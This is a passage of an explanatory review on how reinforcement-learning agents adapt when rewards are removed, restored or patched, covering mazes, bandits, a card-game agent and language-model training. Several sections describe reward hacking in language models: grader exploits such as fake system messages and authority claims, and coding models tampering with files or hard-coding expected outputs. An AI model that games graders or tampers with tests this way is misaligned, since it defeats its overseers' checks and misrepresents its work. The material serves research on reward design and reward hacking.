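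These conditions were easy because only the reward changed, random behaviour was enough to explore the environment, and the arm took about 25 actions to reach a target. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) gave the agent separate models for different regions and a detector for unexpected rewards. After a change, the agent cleared the outdated experience for the affected region and retrained only that region's model. It adapted much faster than agents with the 2023 buffer. The advantage held in two harder versions of the test, one with noisy rewards and one that also made the zone around T1 slippery.

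No published LoCA test appears to cover a newer system, so the failures of MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 are weak evidence about the planning agents of 2026. Recent experiments test related abilities. In *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026) adapted a learned model to changes in a simulated robot's body, surroundings or reward using only seconds of new data. Their method prepares in advance for a known family of changes, whereas a LoCA agent gets no such preparation. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), almost every type of simulated learner performed worse at first when the values of two rewards were swapped, but all the model-based types recovered.

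In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten desirable properties of agents that never stop learning, including a world model that the agent keeps revising. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent shows all ten.

Language-model agents must notice a change before they can respond to it. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) measures how often they recognise that a hidden rule of their environment has changed. Across eight models, the average was 33.5% when one factor in the rule was replaced with another, and 10.8% when the direction of an effect was reversed. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 73.6% and 27.7%. The benchmark tested changed rules rather than removed rewards, and a missing reward may be easier or harder to notice.

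*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes an experiment closer to the three-route maze, in which agents crossed a maze containing lava and continued to train after a sudden change. When safe lava became harmful, Dreamer, a planning system from the same family as DreamerV2, adapted fully and faster than an agent trained with PPO, which never reached the maximum score. When harmful lava became safe and opened a quicker way through, Dreamer never found it. Its old route still worked and its model still ruled out the quicker one, so it had little reason to test the lava again.

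### Habits that outlast their purpose

An agent can also ignore a visible shortcut. In the game Procgen Heist, an agent moves through a maze to reach a gem, and up to three locks can block its path. It has to collect the keys in the order blue, green, red. Researchers trained a small neural network on the game with PPO until it almost always succeeded. They then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where each key and the gem lay in a different arm. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first about 93% of the time.

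The experiment shows that a trained policy does not always take the quickest rewarded route, even when that route is open. In training, the agent had to go to the blue key first whenever all three locks were present, and it kept doing so when no locks remained. Policy confounding, in which an agent's own behaviour makes irrelevant features look like reliable guides, is one source of such habits. The experiment does not show how removing a reward affects learning, because the gem kept its reward and the agent was no longer training. The evidence comes from one game and one small network, mostly from a single saved version of that network.

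The same agent could still reach the other targets. When the researchers added a constant to all the signals in one layer, it went to the green key 94% of the time. A similar change to the first layer sent it to the gem in up to half of the trials.

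## Which remaining route does further training find first?

Training reinforces only behaviour that occurs, so even the route with the highest return has no effect on the policy until the agent completes it. After route A loses its reward, which route the agent learns next depends on the order in which it comes across the remaining routes as well as on their rewards.

### Random exploration finds short routes first

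If the agent picks at random between two choices at each step of the maze, it completes a given route of d steps with probability (1/2)^d. Route C takes 6 steps, so the agent completes it on average once in 64 episodes. Route B takes 20 steps, so the agent completes it about once in a million. After 300 episodes, the agent has a 99% chance of having completed C at least once and a 0.03% chance of having completed B.

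Researchers have built a test task, Deep Sea, around this calculation. The agent moves down a grid of N rows, going left or right at each step, and finds the reward only if every choice is correct. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a random agent's chance of success as 2^−N per episode, and *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) gives the number of episodes it needs as on the order of 2^N. Deep Sea is a harsh case because the agent can't recover from a wrong choice. In a maze where it can turn back, the agent will complete both routes more often than these figures suggest, but it still has more chances to take a wrong turn on the longer one.

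This calculation does not depend on the discount factor. Even when the objective favours neither route, a random agent completes C about 16,000 times for every time it completes B, and each rewarded walk along C makes the agent more likely to take C again. The agent can therefore end up on the quickest route even when it has no incentive to hurry.

A nearby reward can also keep an agent from reaching a much larger one. In RiverSwim, another test task in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, a swimmer earns 5 at the downstream end of a river and 10,000 at the upstream end. Swimming downstream always succeeds, while most upstream strokes have only a 35% chance of success. An agent that has settled on the small reward and only occasionally tries swimming upstream drifts back and almost never reaches the large one.

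More exploration would help, but it also loses the agent some reward. In the model in *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026), the agent explores at a fixed rate, so it keeps losing reward to exploration even after it has found what it was looking for. A more distant reward takes more exploration to reach. If the reward is too small or too distant, the agent does best not to explore.

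### A trained agent mostly repeats itself

By the time the designer removes A's reward, the agent no longer chooses at random. Suppose it turns away from the near door only 1% of the time, and both B and C begin with that turn. If it chooses at random after that, it completes C about once in 3,200 episodes and B about once in 52 million. Training on A has made C 50 times rarer than it was for an untrained agent.

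Ordinary training can narrow a policy in this way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) tracked a language-model search agent's entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as the agent stopped exploring. This was a single run, but the cause is general. When training makes rewarded choices more probable, the others become less probable.

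Rare choices are also slow to recover. A policy typically gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities, so that a higher score means a more frequent action. As Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain, policy-gradient training changes each score at this rate:

change in score = probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward)

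If an action's probability is close to zero, its score hardly changes, however good the action is. Mei and Osband illustrate this with an example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), in which the policy chooses the worst of three actions 94% of the time. An agent might behave similarly after its usual route has lost most of its reward.

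| Action | Reward | Starting probability | Reward minus average | Initial change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.851 | +0.009 |
| Second best | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.751 | +0.038 |
| Old habit | 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.049 | −0.046 |

The second-best action gains more than four times as fast as the best one because the agent chooses it five times as often. The policy drifts towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to escape. If the best action starts with a probability of 5% and the second-best with 1%, the policy gets close to the optimum in about 100 updates. Both calculations use the true average rewards, so unlucky samples don't cause the delay. The delay does depend on the update rule. Mei and Osband propose a rule that largely ignores below-average actions, and with it the policy escapes much faster from the same starting point.

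Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, studied policies that almost always chose an action that was no longer good. The usual update depends partly on how improbable the chosen action was, so when the agent takes the same action almost every time, even a reward far below what was expected barely changes the policy. In one test with three actions, they started the policy with a probability of more than 99.99% on an action whose average reward was zero. The usual method learned nothing useful in 1,000 attempts.

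They also trained agents on Mountain Car and swapped the left and right controls halfway through. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the usual method did not recover. Their own method did, because its estimate of the expected reward was suddenly too high, which pushed the policy back towards trying everything. The swap changed what the actions did, so it resembles a blocked route more than a removed one, but in both cases the agent has to abandon a strong habit.

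### Exposure in a language-model experiment

Researchers can measure these habits in a language model before training by sampling thousands of responses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used such measurements to predict which loophole a model would exploit first. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. A second language model, the grader, compared each answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward.

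Graders of this kind sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics. The study covers 14 such shortcuts, including bare punctuation, unsupported claims of correctness and fake system messages. Nearly all are much shorter than a worked solution, so speed explains little about why a model finds one before another.

The researchers define a pattern's exposure as the product of two rates:

exposure = how often the starting policy produces the pattern × how often the grader accepts it

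A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewarded responses that contain it in each training step. It is calculated by multiplying the pattern's share of responses by the rate at which the grader accepts it, then by 256, the number of responses per step. If a pattern makes up 2.13% of responses and the grader accepts it 61% of the time, its exposure is about 3.3. A pattern that the model never produces has zero exposure, even if the grader would always accept it.

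The untouched model produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for training to pick up. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these amounts across three versions so that every pattern appeared once at each level. This let them vary how often the model produced a pattern while keeping the grader's acceptance rate the same.

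They then sampled 4,000 responses from each version for each set of problems, calculated the exposures and recorded their predictions. Each training run lasted 300 steps. Every ten steps, the model answered 100 test problems twice. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

| Main runs | Number | Graders | Problems | Runs with exploitation |
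|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 24 | 4 | Hard or easy | 7 |
| Held-out graders | 9 | 3 others | Hard | 5 |
| No planted patterns | 3 | 1 of the core graders | Hard | 0 |

In all 12 runs with exploitation, further training first found the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 runs and was the one the model produced most often in only 2. In 5 runs, it had the highest value on neither rate but had the highest combination of the two.

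Acceptance rate alone still predicted well whether the model would exploit a pattern at all. It scored 0.937 in the core runs, compared with 0.974 for exposure, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grader's overall accuracy was a poor predictor. One grader judged 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. When the model it was built from did the grading, exploitation occurred in only one run, even though that grader was less accurate (93.3%), because it accepted the relevant patterns less often.

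The researchers tested the two factors against each other in six further runs. In each run they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. One pattern was more common, and the grader accepted the other more often. The more common pattern had the higher exposure in four runs, and the more often accepted pattern had it in the other two. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs.

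Doubling a pattern's exposure also roughly halved the time before exploitation began. The fitted curve gives about 140 steps for an exposure of 2 and about 67 for an exposure of 4. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

The researchers classed problems as hard if the original model solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it solved them five to seven times. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems. It occurred in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, even though some patterns in those runs had exposures as high as 9.4.

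The explanation lies in how GRPO scores answers. Within each group of answers to the same problem, it subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it. If the grader gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to the rest, and accepts a fraction q of a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

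√(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems, which gave each accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61% to 67% of answers to easy problems, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted shortcut therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one, and on hard problems it was often the only rewarded answer in its group.

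A rejected shortcut has a negative advantage, so a pattern gains on average only if the grader accepts it more often than the group's other answers. This is harder on easy problems, where the grader accepts more of the model's genuine solutions. A pattern accepted 60% of the time would gain a lot in a group where the average is 20%, but would lose where the average is 65%. But the hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, and the researchers did not train on sets drawn from a single source, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

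The formula also applies to an agent that has just lost its usual reward. If the maze agent were trained with GRPO and all eight attempts in a group took A, they would all score 0 and the policy would not change. If one attempt happened to reach the far door, its advantage would be about 2.5 whether it went through the gap or round the wall, so training would strongly reinforce whichever alternative the agent found first.

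### Four runs with one pattern masked

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the core runs on hard problems with one pattern masked, so that a rule rejected it even if the grader accepted it. This is the study's closest test of a removed route, because the model could still produce the pattern but earned no reward for it. Unlike the maze agent, though, the model had never been rewarded for the pattern, because each run started again from the fine-tuned model. The test therefore shows what training finds when one option is never rewarded, but not how an agent gives up a route it has already learned.

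In two runs, the researchers masked the pattern that the grader accepted most often, and in the other two they masked the pattern that had won the original run. They chose cases where exposure and acceptance rate pointed to different winners, and recorded their predictions before training.

| Masked pattern | Winner of the repeated run | Was the exposure prediction right? |
|---|---|---|
| Most accepted (two runs) | The same pattern as in the original run | Yes, in both |
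| Original winner, first grader | The pattern with the next-highest exposure | Yes |
| Original winner, second grader | The pattern ranked third by exposure after masking | No |

Predictions based on exposure were correct in three of the four runs, while predictions based on acceptance rate alone were correct in none. In those three runs, exploitation began at steps 50, 60 and 80, all within the predicted ranges. Masking the most accepted pattern did not change which pattern the model came to exploit, because the model was already collecting more rewards from another one.

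The failed prediction was that training would first find text posing as a system message. The model produced such text often enough to give it the highest exposure, but the grader accepted it only 30% of the time. The grader accepted 26% of all the starting model's answers, so this pattern was barely better than average and training hardly reinforced it. Training instead first found a claim of authority that the answer was correct, which the grader accepted about 61% of the time.

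A second score, which subtracts the average acceptance rate before multiplying by frequency, correctly ranked the system-message pattern lower. But it still ranked a bare assertion that the answer was provably correct above the pattern the model found first, with an exposure of 2.15 against 2.04. That gap is small enough that chance may have decided the order.

Masking the originally dominant pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, which is one and two tests, since the researchers tested the model every ten steps. The other patterns were already present in the model's responses, and one of them soon became dominant. Designers who repeatedly patch loopholes can face the same problem on a larger scale.

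### How a better-paid route can take over later

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts which pattern comes first but not which one lasts. In six of the runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and in all six the grader accepted the second pattern more often than the first.

The average reward in each group explains the change. At the start, most responses are ordinary attempts at the problem, and any pattern that earns more reward than these can become more common. Once the first pattern fills most of each group, the average approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. Another pattern can then become more common only if the grader accepts it more often than the first.

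The model also has to keep producing a pattern long enough for it to take hold. In two runs with the same pair of planted patterns, the pattern that took hold first had an acceptance rate of 61% and the other had a rate of 90%. In one run, the second pattern took hold 20 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. In the other run, the model had stopped producing the second pattern, so the first stayed. With a different pair, the delay before the second pattern took hold was 10 steps in one run and 130 in the other.

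In the maze, an agent that had settled on C could switch to B if the designer raised B's reward enough, but only if the agent still sometimes walked the long corridor.

### How far the result extends

The experiment used one small model, 14 known patterns and maths problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of the model, and the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The six runs with two patterns used a more realistic share, but those patterns were still planted and did not arise by themselves. A larger model might also find unlisted shortcuts, and nobody can calculate an exposure for those.

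Studies of coding tasks support the view that the starting policy matters. Lyu and colleagues cite CATCH, a 2026 test environment with deliberate loopholes, as evidence that a model's initial tendency to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking emerges. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle written as a small program. The models could solve it honestly or pass by tampering with the files. Only two of the eight models learned to tamper when reinforcement learning was their only extra training.

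The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 answers from a stronger model, of which about 1.2% contained cheating. During reinforcement learning, two of these models tampered in 80% to 90% of their answers at the peak, although one model of similar size almost never did. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning one of the susceptible models, its tampering stayed near zero throughout. In a separate test with smaller models, higher shares of cheating examples generally led to earlier tampering.

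Instructions can have a similar effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks.

However, how often a model hacks at the start does not fully determine which route training finds first. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took longer to reach 50% hacked answers. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem. Sampling more answers could make hacking take hold earlier because it gave the model more chances to find a rare exploit. In one environment, faulty programs that passed only the visible tests were fairly common at first, but hard-coding the expected outputs, which was initially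 much rarer, eventually dominated.

These results limit what exposure can predict across training set-ups. Within one run, the best-supported expectation is that training first finds the route the agent most often tries and gets rewarded for. This is often the quickest route, because an agent exploring at random completes short routes far more often than long ones.

Earlier habits can reverse the order in which the agent learns the routes. Suppose the maze agent had practised the long corridor before it learned A, and still made each correct move there 95% of the time. If it turned away from A in 1% of episodes, it would complete B about once in 265 episodes. After turning away from A, it would leave the corridor for the gap at most 5% of the time, so it would complete C no more than once in 2,000 episodes. The agent would probably learn B, the intended route, first, although B takes 14 more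 steps than C. With a discount factor below 1, C would still have the higher return, and the agent could switch to it later if it kept trying the gap.

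## Does an agent return to a dropped route when its reward comes back?

If the designer of the example maze puts the reward of 10 back at the near door, route A is the best route again, provided the discount factor is below 1. An agent that has switched to C still receives 10 at the far door, so nothing it experiences shows that A has improved until it walks the short corridor again.

Wang and colleagues measured how long an agent can take to return to a dropped route after the route's reward comes back. They used SpireZero, their agent for the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, and could reverse each of the game's rule changes separately.

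### SpireZero and two real updates

*Slay the Spire 2* is a single-player card game. Each game, called a run, begins with a small, weak deck. The player adds cards while fighting through about 50 floors, and wins by defeating two bosses in a row at the end. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) reports that people who upload their runs win 11% to 20% of them at the highest difficulty, and that the best language models win up to 35% on an older version of the game.

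SpireZero wins 73% at that difficulty, averaged over the five original characters. It learned only from its own games and does not search ahead when it chooses a move. Its reward is 1 for a win, plus 0.01 for each floor climbed and 0.2 for each boss that ends an act. Training does not discount later rewards.

AlphaDefect, which Chen and colleagues built independently, also uses PPO but receives more help, including a computed preview of each action's effects. When both agents played the same games without search, SpireZero won about six percentage points more with two characters and did equally well with two others, so its habits are those of a strong player.

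Version 0.113 of the game arrived midway through training, when the agents won roughly 40% to 60% of their runs. The win rate of the agent playing the Ironclad, one of the characters, fell by 10 percentage points. The researchers reversed the changes one at a time and traced almost all of the drop to one card, *Forgotten Ritual*. A few hours of further training restored the win rate.

Version 0.114 mostly affected another character, the Fool, whose win rate fell from 55% to 21%. This time the drop came from 40 changed cards, none of which accounted for more than a few percentage points. After 300 million further decisions (roughly 11 to 29 hours of training at the reported speeds), the agent had regained 10 of the 34 lost points, about the same pace at which it had originally learned the character.

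The Fool's update also made 12 cards stronger. The agent began to take one of them but still almost never took eight others. Over the same period, it stopped taking several cards that the update had weakened.

### One card, weakened and then restored

*Forgotten Ritual* originally gave the player energy, which is used to play other cards. The Ironclad agent took it in three of every four opportunities. After version 0.113, the card gave energy only if the player had "exhausted" another card (removed it from the fight) in the same turn.

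The update changed the transition function T rather than the reward function R, since the reward for winning stayed the same. However, it affected the decision to take the card much as removing a reward would. The agent could still choose the card, but without a partner the card no longer helped it win.

The agent stopped taking the card, although it could have learned to combine it with one that exhausts other cards. The researchers then restored the card's original rule and watched what the adapted agent did.

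| Stage | Further training at that stage | How often the agent took the card |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | None | Three times in four |
| After the update | About 35 million decisions | Half as often as before |
| Later in the same training | Not much more | Never |
| Original rule restored | None | Never, in 156 offers |
| Original rule restored | About 200 million decisions | Still never |
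| Original rule restored | 400 to 500 million decisions | About half as often as before the update |

The agent's use of the card halved over about 35 million decisions and took 11 to 14 times as many to return to half its former level. Recovery began only because the game occasionally puts a copy of the card into the player's hand during a fight. The agent could then play the card without having chosen it for its deck, and its preference for the card grew from those few occasions.

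When the researchers returned the adapted agent to the old version of the game, it won as often as an agent that had never left that version. A developer who tracked only win rates would have wrongly concluded that the agent had recovered completely.

The adapted agent had found other ways to win, so the restored card may have added little to the decks it now built. This could also explain why the agent was slow to return to the card. Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to the agent's lack of experience with the card, but their experiment does not separate the two causes.

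The researchers ruled out the possibility that the agent failed to learn the new combination because it misunderstood the changed rule. They collected situations in which the agent held *Forgotten Ritual* together with a card that could activate it. The agent rarely wasted *Forgotten Ritual* by playing it too early, and when the researchers played the activating card for it, it often played *Forgotten Ritual* next. But it seldom played the activating card itself. AlphaDefect behaved the same way.

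More broadly, both agents neglect cards that pay off only in combination, although strong human players take the best-known of these in a third to a half of their opportunities. The first card of a combination brings no benefit until the others arrive, so an agent that learns from its own results is unlikely to learn to take it.

### Why dropping is faster than rediscovering

An agent quickly finds out when a route it uses regularly gets worse, but after it stops using the route, it gets almost no evidence that the route has improved.

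In the earlier maze calculation, a model-free agent abandoned A after five unrewarded walks, when its estimate for the first step had fallen to 6.97. If the designer restores the reward at that point, the next few walks along A lower the estimate further, because the effect of the unrewarded walks is still moving back towards the entrance. The estimate falls to 2.71 after four rewarded walks and does not pass C's estimate of 7.74 until the twelfth.

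Those twelve walks also take many more episodes than the five unrewarded ones. The agent took the five unrewarded walks in five episodes, because A was its usual route. If it now walks A in only 1% of episodes, it needs about 1,200 episodes to complete twelve walks.

Chen and colleagues point out that luck in *Slay the Spire 2* can win a badly played run or lose a well-played one, so a single result is weak evidence about the decisions that led to it. A few chance uses of a restored card therefore provide little evidence of its value and will hardly change the policy.

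Psychologists and economists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, because someone burned by a stove may avoid it even when it is cold. People who avoid an option after a bad experience never collect the evidence that would correct their opinion of it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, proposed the effect as an alternative explanation for behaviour that looks like risk aversion or resistance to change.

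*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that the effect can occur without complete avoidance. In one example, an option's reward varies randomly around an average of 0. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if its average so far is positive, and otherwise only once more. On average, a first average of +1 then shrinks to about +0.17, because the ten new results dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, about 59% of such learners end up underestimating the option, even though each one averages all the rewards it has seen.

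Researchers have also studied this problem in bandit tasks, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* that the number of times standard algorithms try a poor option grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles it. This is efficient while the rewards stay the same, but it gives the algorithm very few chances to detect that a poor option has become the best one.

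### The blocking maze and the shortcut maze

A planning agent first has to discover that something has changed, but it can then recalculate all its routes immediately. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) demonstrated this with two small mazes. Sutton's Dyna-Q agents learned a model of the maze as they moved. After each real step, they practised on ten steps simulated with that model. One version, now called Dyna-Q+, also received a bonus for actions it had not tried recently.

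In the blocking maze, the agents first learned a short path to the goal. After 1,000 steps, Sutton blocked this path and opened a longer one. Both Dyna-Q agents reliably found the new path after about 800 more steps, because their failed attempts to follow the old path corrected their models.

In the shortcut maze, only a long path was available at first. After 3,000 steps, Sutton opened a shorter path and left the long one as it was. Only Dyna-Q+, the agent with the bonus, found the shorter path. The agent without the bonus kept taking the long path, which still led to the goal. Its model still contained a barrier where the opening now was, so more planning with that model could not help. In Balloch's lava maze, the planner Dreamer missed a quicker way through for a similar reason.

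(In the terms used here, Sutton's "shortcut" was a legitimate fast route.)

Dyna-Q+ adds its bonus to the rewards that the agent uses in learning:

reward used for learning = reward + ε × √n

Here n is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action in the real maze, and ε is a small constant. An action untried for 10,000 steps gets ten times the bonus of one untried for 100. Simulated practice carries the bonus back to earlier steps, so the agent can plan a long trip just to test one neglected action.

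In the three-route maze, an agent of this kind would eventually check the near door again. One rewarded visit would correct its model, and it could then switch back to A without the twelve walks the model-free agent needs. Each neglected step has its own bonus, so the agent would also test the long corridor, route B.

Because of this checking, Dyna-Q+ earned rewards at a slightly lower rate than the ordinary agent towards the end of the first 3,000 steps, before the maze changed. In a maze that never changes, it eventually does worse. Sutton suggested setting the size of the bonus according to how often the environment changes.

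*Space-sampled Value Decay* achieves something similar without a model. Its method picks states at random and moves their estimated values a small fraction of the way towards a fixed baseline. Ordinary learning keeps correcting the values of states the agent visits, while the values of unvisited states drift towards the baseline. If the baseline is high, these states gradually become attractive again.

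In the maze, suppose the baseline is 10 and each adjustment closes 0.1% of the remaining gap. If C's estimate stays at 7.74, the estimate for A, the abandoned route, would rise from 6.97 and overtake it after about 290 adjustments. With a baseline of 0, A's estimate would fall instead, and the agent would have even less reason to return. Moving an old, low estimate toward a baseline therefore helps only if the baseline is optimistic.

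In all six changing environments the researchers tested, the method outperformed the algorithms it extended. But it requires a way to generate realistic states at random, which is difficult when the agent's observations are images.

### How often training has to show an opening

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, studied a shortcut that was open in some training episodes and closed in others, unlike the one in Sutton's maze, which stayed open once it had opened. They used PPO to train agents to reach an invisible target at the end of a corridor. A pink wall normally blocked a more direct way into the corridor, so the agents had to go round. At the start of each training episode, the environment removed the wall with a fixed probability, which differed between groups of agents.

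All the agents quickly learned the long way round, but their use of the direct route depended on how often it had been open during training. When it was open in 10% of training episodes, the agents used it in only about half of the later tests where it was available. When it was open in 30% or more, they used it almost every time.

These agents could see whether the wall was there, so an agent can fail to use a visible, rewarded opening that was rare in its training. Liu and Borisyuk think that all the agents could eventually learn to use every opening. In their experiment, unlike the SpireZero one, the direct route was occasionally available from the start. The results therefore show how much exposure an agent needs to learn an option, but not how much it needs to return to one it has dropped.

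### Making an agent try again

If an agent doesn't return to an option by itself, the designer can force it to. Wang and colleagues tested this on the Ironclad's cards that exhaust other cards or benefit when cards are exhausted. In half of the training games, the agent had to take every such card it was offered. The researchers kept these forced choices out of the policy's learning signal so that training could not directly reinforce them.

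In the other half of its games, where it chose freely, the agent then began to take the cards. It first learned to take *Stoke*, which works alone, then *Feel No Pain*, which needs *Stoke*, and finally *Dark Embrace*, which needs both.

Forced experience got the agent past the first card of a combination, where learning from its own choices had stalled. The researchers report this result for these three cards, not for the restored *Forgotten Ritual*. Forcing would probably also have shortened the period of 200 million decisions in which the agent left the restored card untouched, but the experiment did not measure this.

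Huang and colleagues' procedure for bandit tasks tries every option once at regular intervals and otherwise uses an ordinary algorithm to choose. A separate detector monitors the rewards from each option, and when it finds a change, the procedure discards its old data and starts learning again. As in the SpireZero experiment, the ordinary algorithm does not learn from the scheduled trials. If the maze agent followed such a schedule, with three routes and 3% of episodes set aside, it would walk each route at least once every 100 episodes.

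Forced tries reduce the agent's reward whenever the other options are still worse, so designers prefer to avoid them. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) mentions two cases in which algorithms work without them. In one, all the options change at the same moment, so the agent can detect the change from the option it is already using. In the other, rewards can only fall, so a rejected option never becomes better than it was.

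Another approach is to explore only when something seems to have changed. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) proposes MORPHIN, a method in which the agent goes back to exploring at random when its total reward per episode departs far enough from the running average. The paper tests it in a grid where the goal switches between two opposite corners every 300 episodes, so the reward repeatedly returns to a place it had left. MORPHIN took an average of 136, 175 and 168 episodes to adapt to the first three switches. An ordinary model-free agent, which explored less as training went on, took 256 episodes after the first switch and did not adapt in time after the next two.

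Each of these switches removed the reward that the agent was collecting, which made the change easy to detect. In a traffic-light simulation, MORPHIN detected when traffic became heavier but not when it later became lighter, because the new rewards fell within the range of earlier rewards. The restored door in the maze would be even harder to detect. An agent on route C receives 10 before and after the change, so a detector that monitors only the agent's own rewards cannot detect it.

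### When a designer removes a reward only for a while

A temporary removal can therefore suppress a behaviour for much longer than the removal lasts. At SpireZero's reported training speeds, the use of *Forgotten Ritual* halved in about one to three and a half hours of training (35 million decisions), but took between 14 hours and two days (400 to 500 million decisions) to come halfway back. If a designer stops rewarding the short corridor during building work, the agent might not start using it again as soon as the work is finished.

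The same delay can mislead a designer who wants to remove a behaviour permanently. If a later update accidentally restores the reward for a closed loophole, the agent may ignore the loophole through many tests and start using it much later, after coming across the reward a few times by chance.

Restoring a copy of the agent saved before the removal is a quicker way to bring back the dropped route. When Wang and colleagues restored the old *Forgotten Ritual* for the Ironclad agent that had not yet adapted to the update, the agent regained all 10 lost points without any training. Restoring a saved copy also discards everything the agent has learned since, so it suits a short interruption better than a long one.

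## What has happened when experimenters removed a reward or closed a loophole?

With a discount factor below 1, route C in the example maze is quicker than B, easier to find and worth more in discounted reward, so an agent that settles on C after A loses its reward could be doing so for any of these reasons. A designer could learn more by cutting C's reward from 10 to 2. With a discount factor of 0.95, C would then be worth 1.55 and B 3.77, so B would have the higher discounted reward while C would still be quicker and easier to find.

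None of the experiments below has this design, though some provide evidence against particular explanations. In three of them, the experimenters removed part of the reward and trained a fresh copy of the model without it, so these three don't test how an agent abandons an old route.

### A model that stopped using its tools

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to judge which of two long answers was better. Before deciding, the model could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, and choosing the right search tool earned up to 0.5 more, but only if the verdict was correct.

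The researchers then trained a version that earned a reward only for correct verdicts. It gave shorter responses, avoided the search tools and judged directly from its internal knowledge, and its performance dropped noticeably. The researchers call this "lazy searching", and it counts as a shortcut here because they wanted verdicts to rest on retrieved evidence. Of the three experiments, this one shows most clearly an agent falling back on a quick route, but there is no mention of repeated runs in the account of it.

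A higher reward for answering directly is an unlikely explanation. A correct verdict earned the same reward with or without a search, and searching seems to make correct verdicts much more common. The full system averaged 91.3% accuracy on three test sets, while a model of the same size trained on the same data without tools reached 68.0%. The two systems differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of searching. Still, a model that searched well would probably have earned more reward than one that answered directly, even without the extra reward for choosing the right tool.

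The remaining possible explanations are speed and ease of discovery, which this design can't separate. A direct verdict is short, and an untrained model can produce one immediately. A useful search requires choosing the right tool, writing a good query and interpreting the results sensibly. To test the two explanations separately, researchers could first fine-tune the model on examples of good searches, so that it searched often from the start, and then reward only its verdicts. If the model still stopped searching, the difficulty of discovering how to search would not be the reason.

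Hu and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving the model the tool reward even after a wrong verdict. The model then searched too much, both in training and in later tests. Doubling the tool reward made no significant difference as long as the model still needed a correct verdict to earn it.

### An agent that searched too much

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports what looks like the opposite result. (The book's subtitle is *What Broke & Why*, and its search agent is the one whose falling entropy appeared earlier.) The agent is a 4-billion-parameter model that answers factual questions with the help of a search tool. Its full reward had five parts:

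- a score called F1, which measures how far the answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer
- a bonus for basing the answer on retrieved text
- a deduction for the number of searches
- a deduction for repeating similar searches
- a deduction for malformed tool calls

When Verma trained the agent on F1 alone, it made far more searches than the questions needed, and many of the searches were nearly identical. It did not answer more questions correctly. Training then collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. The book rates this as strong evidence but describes only one such run.

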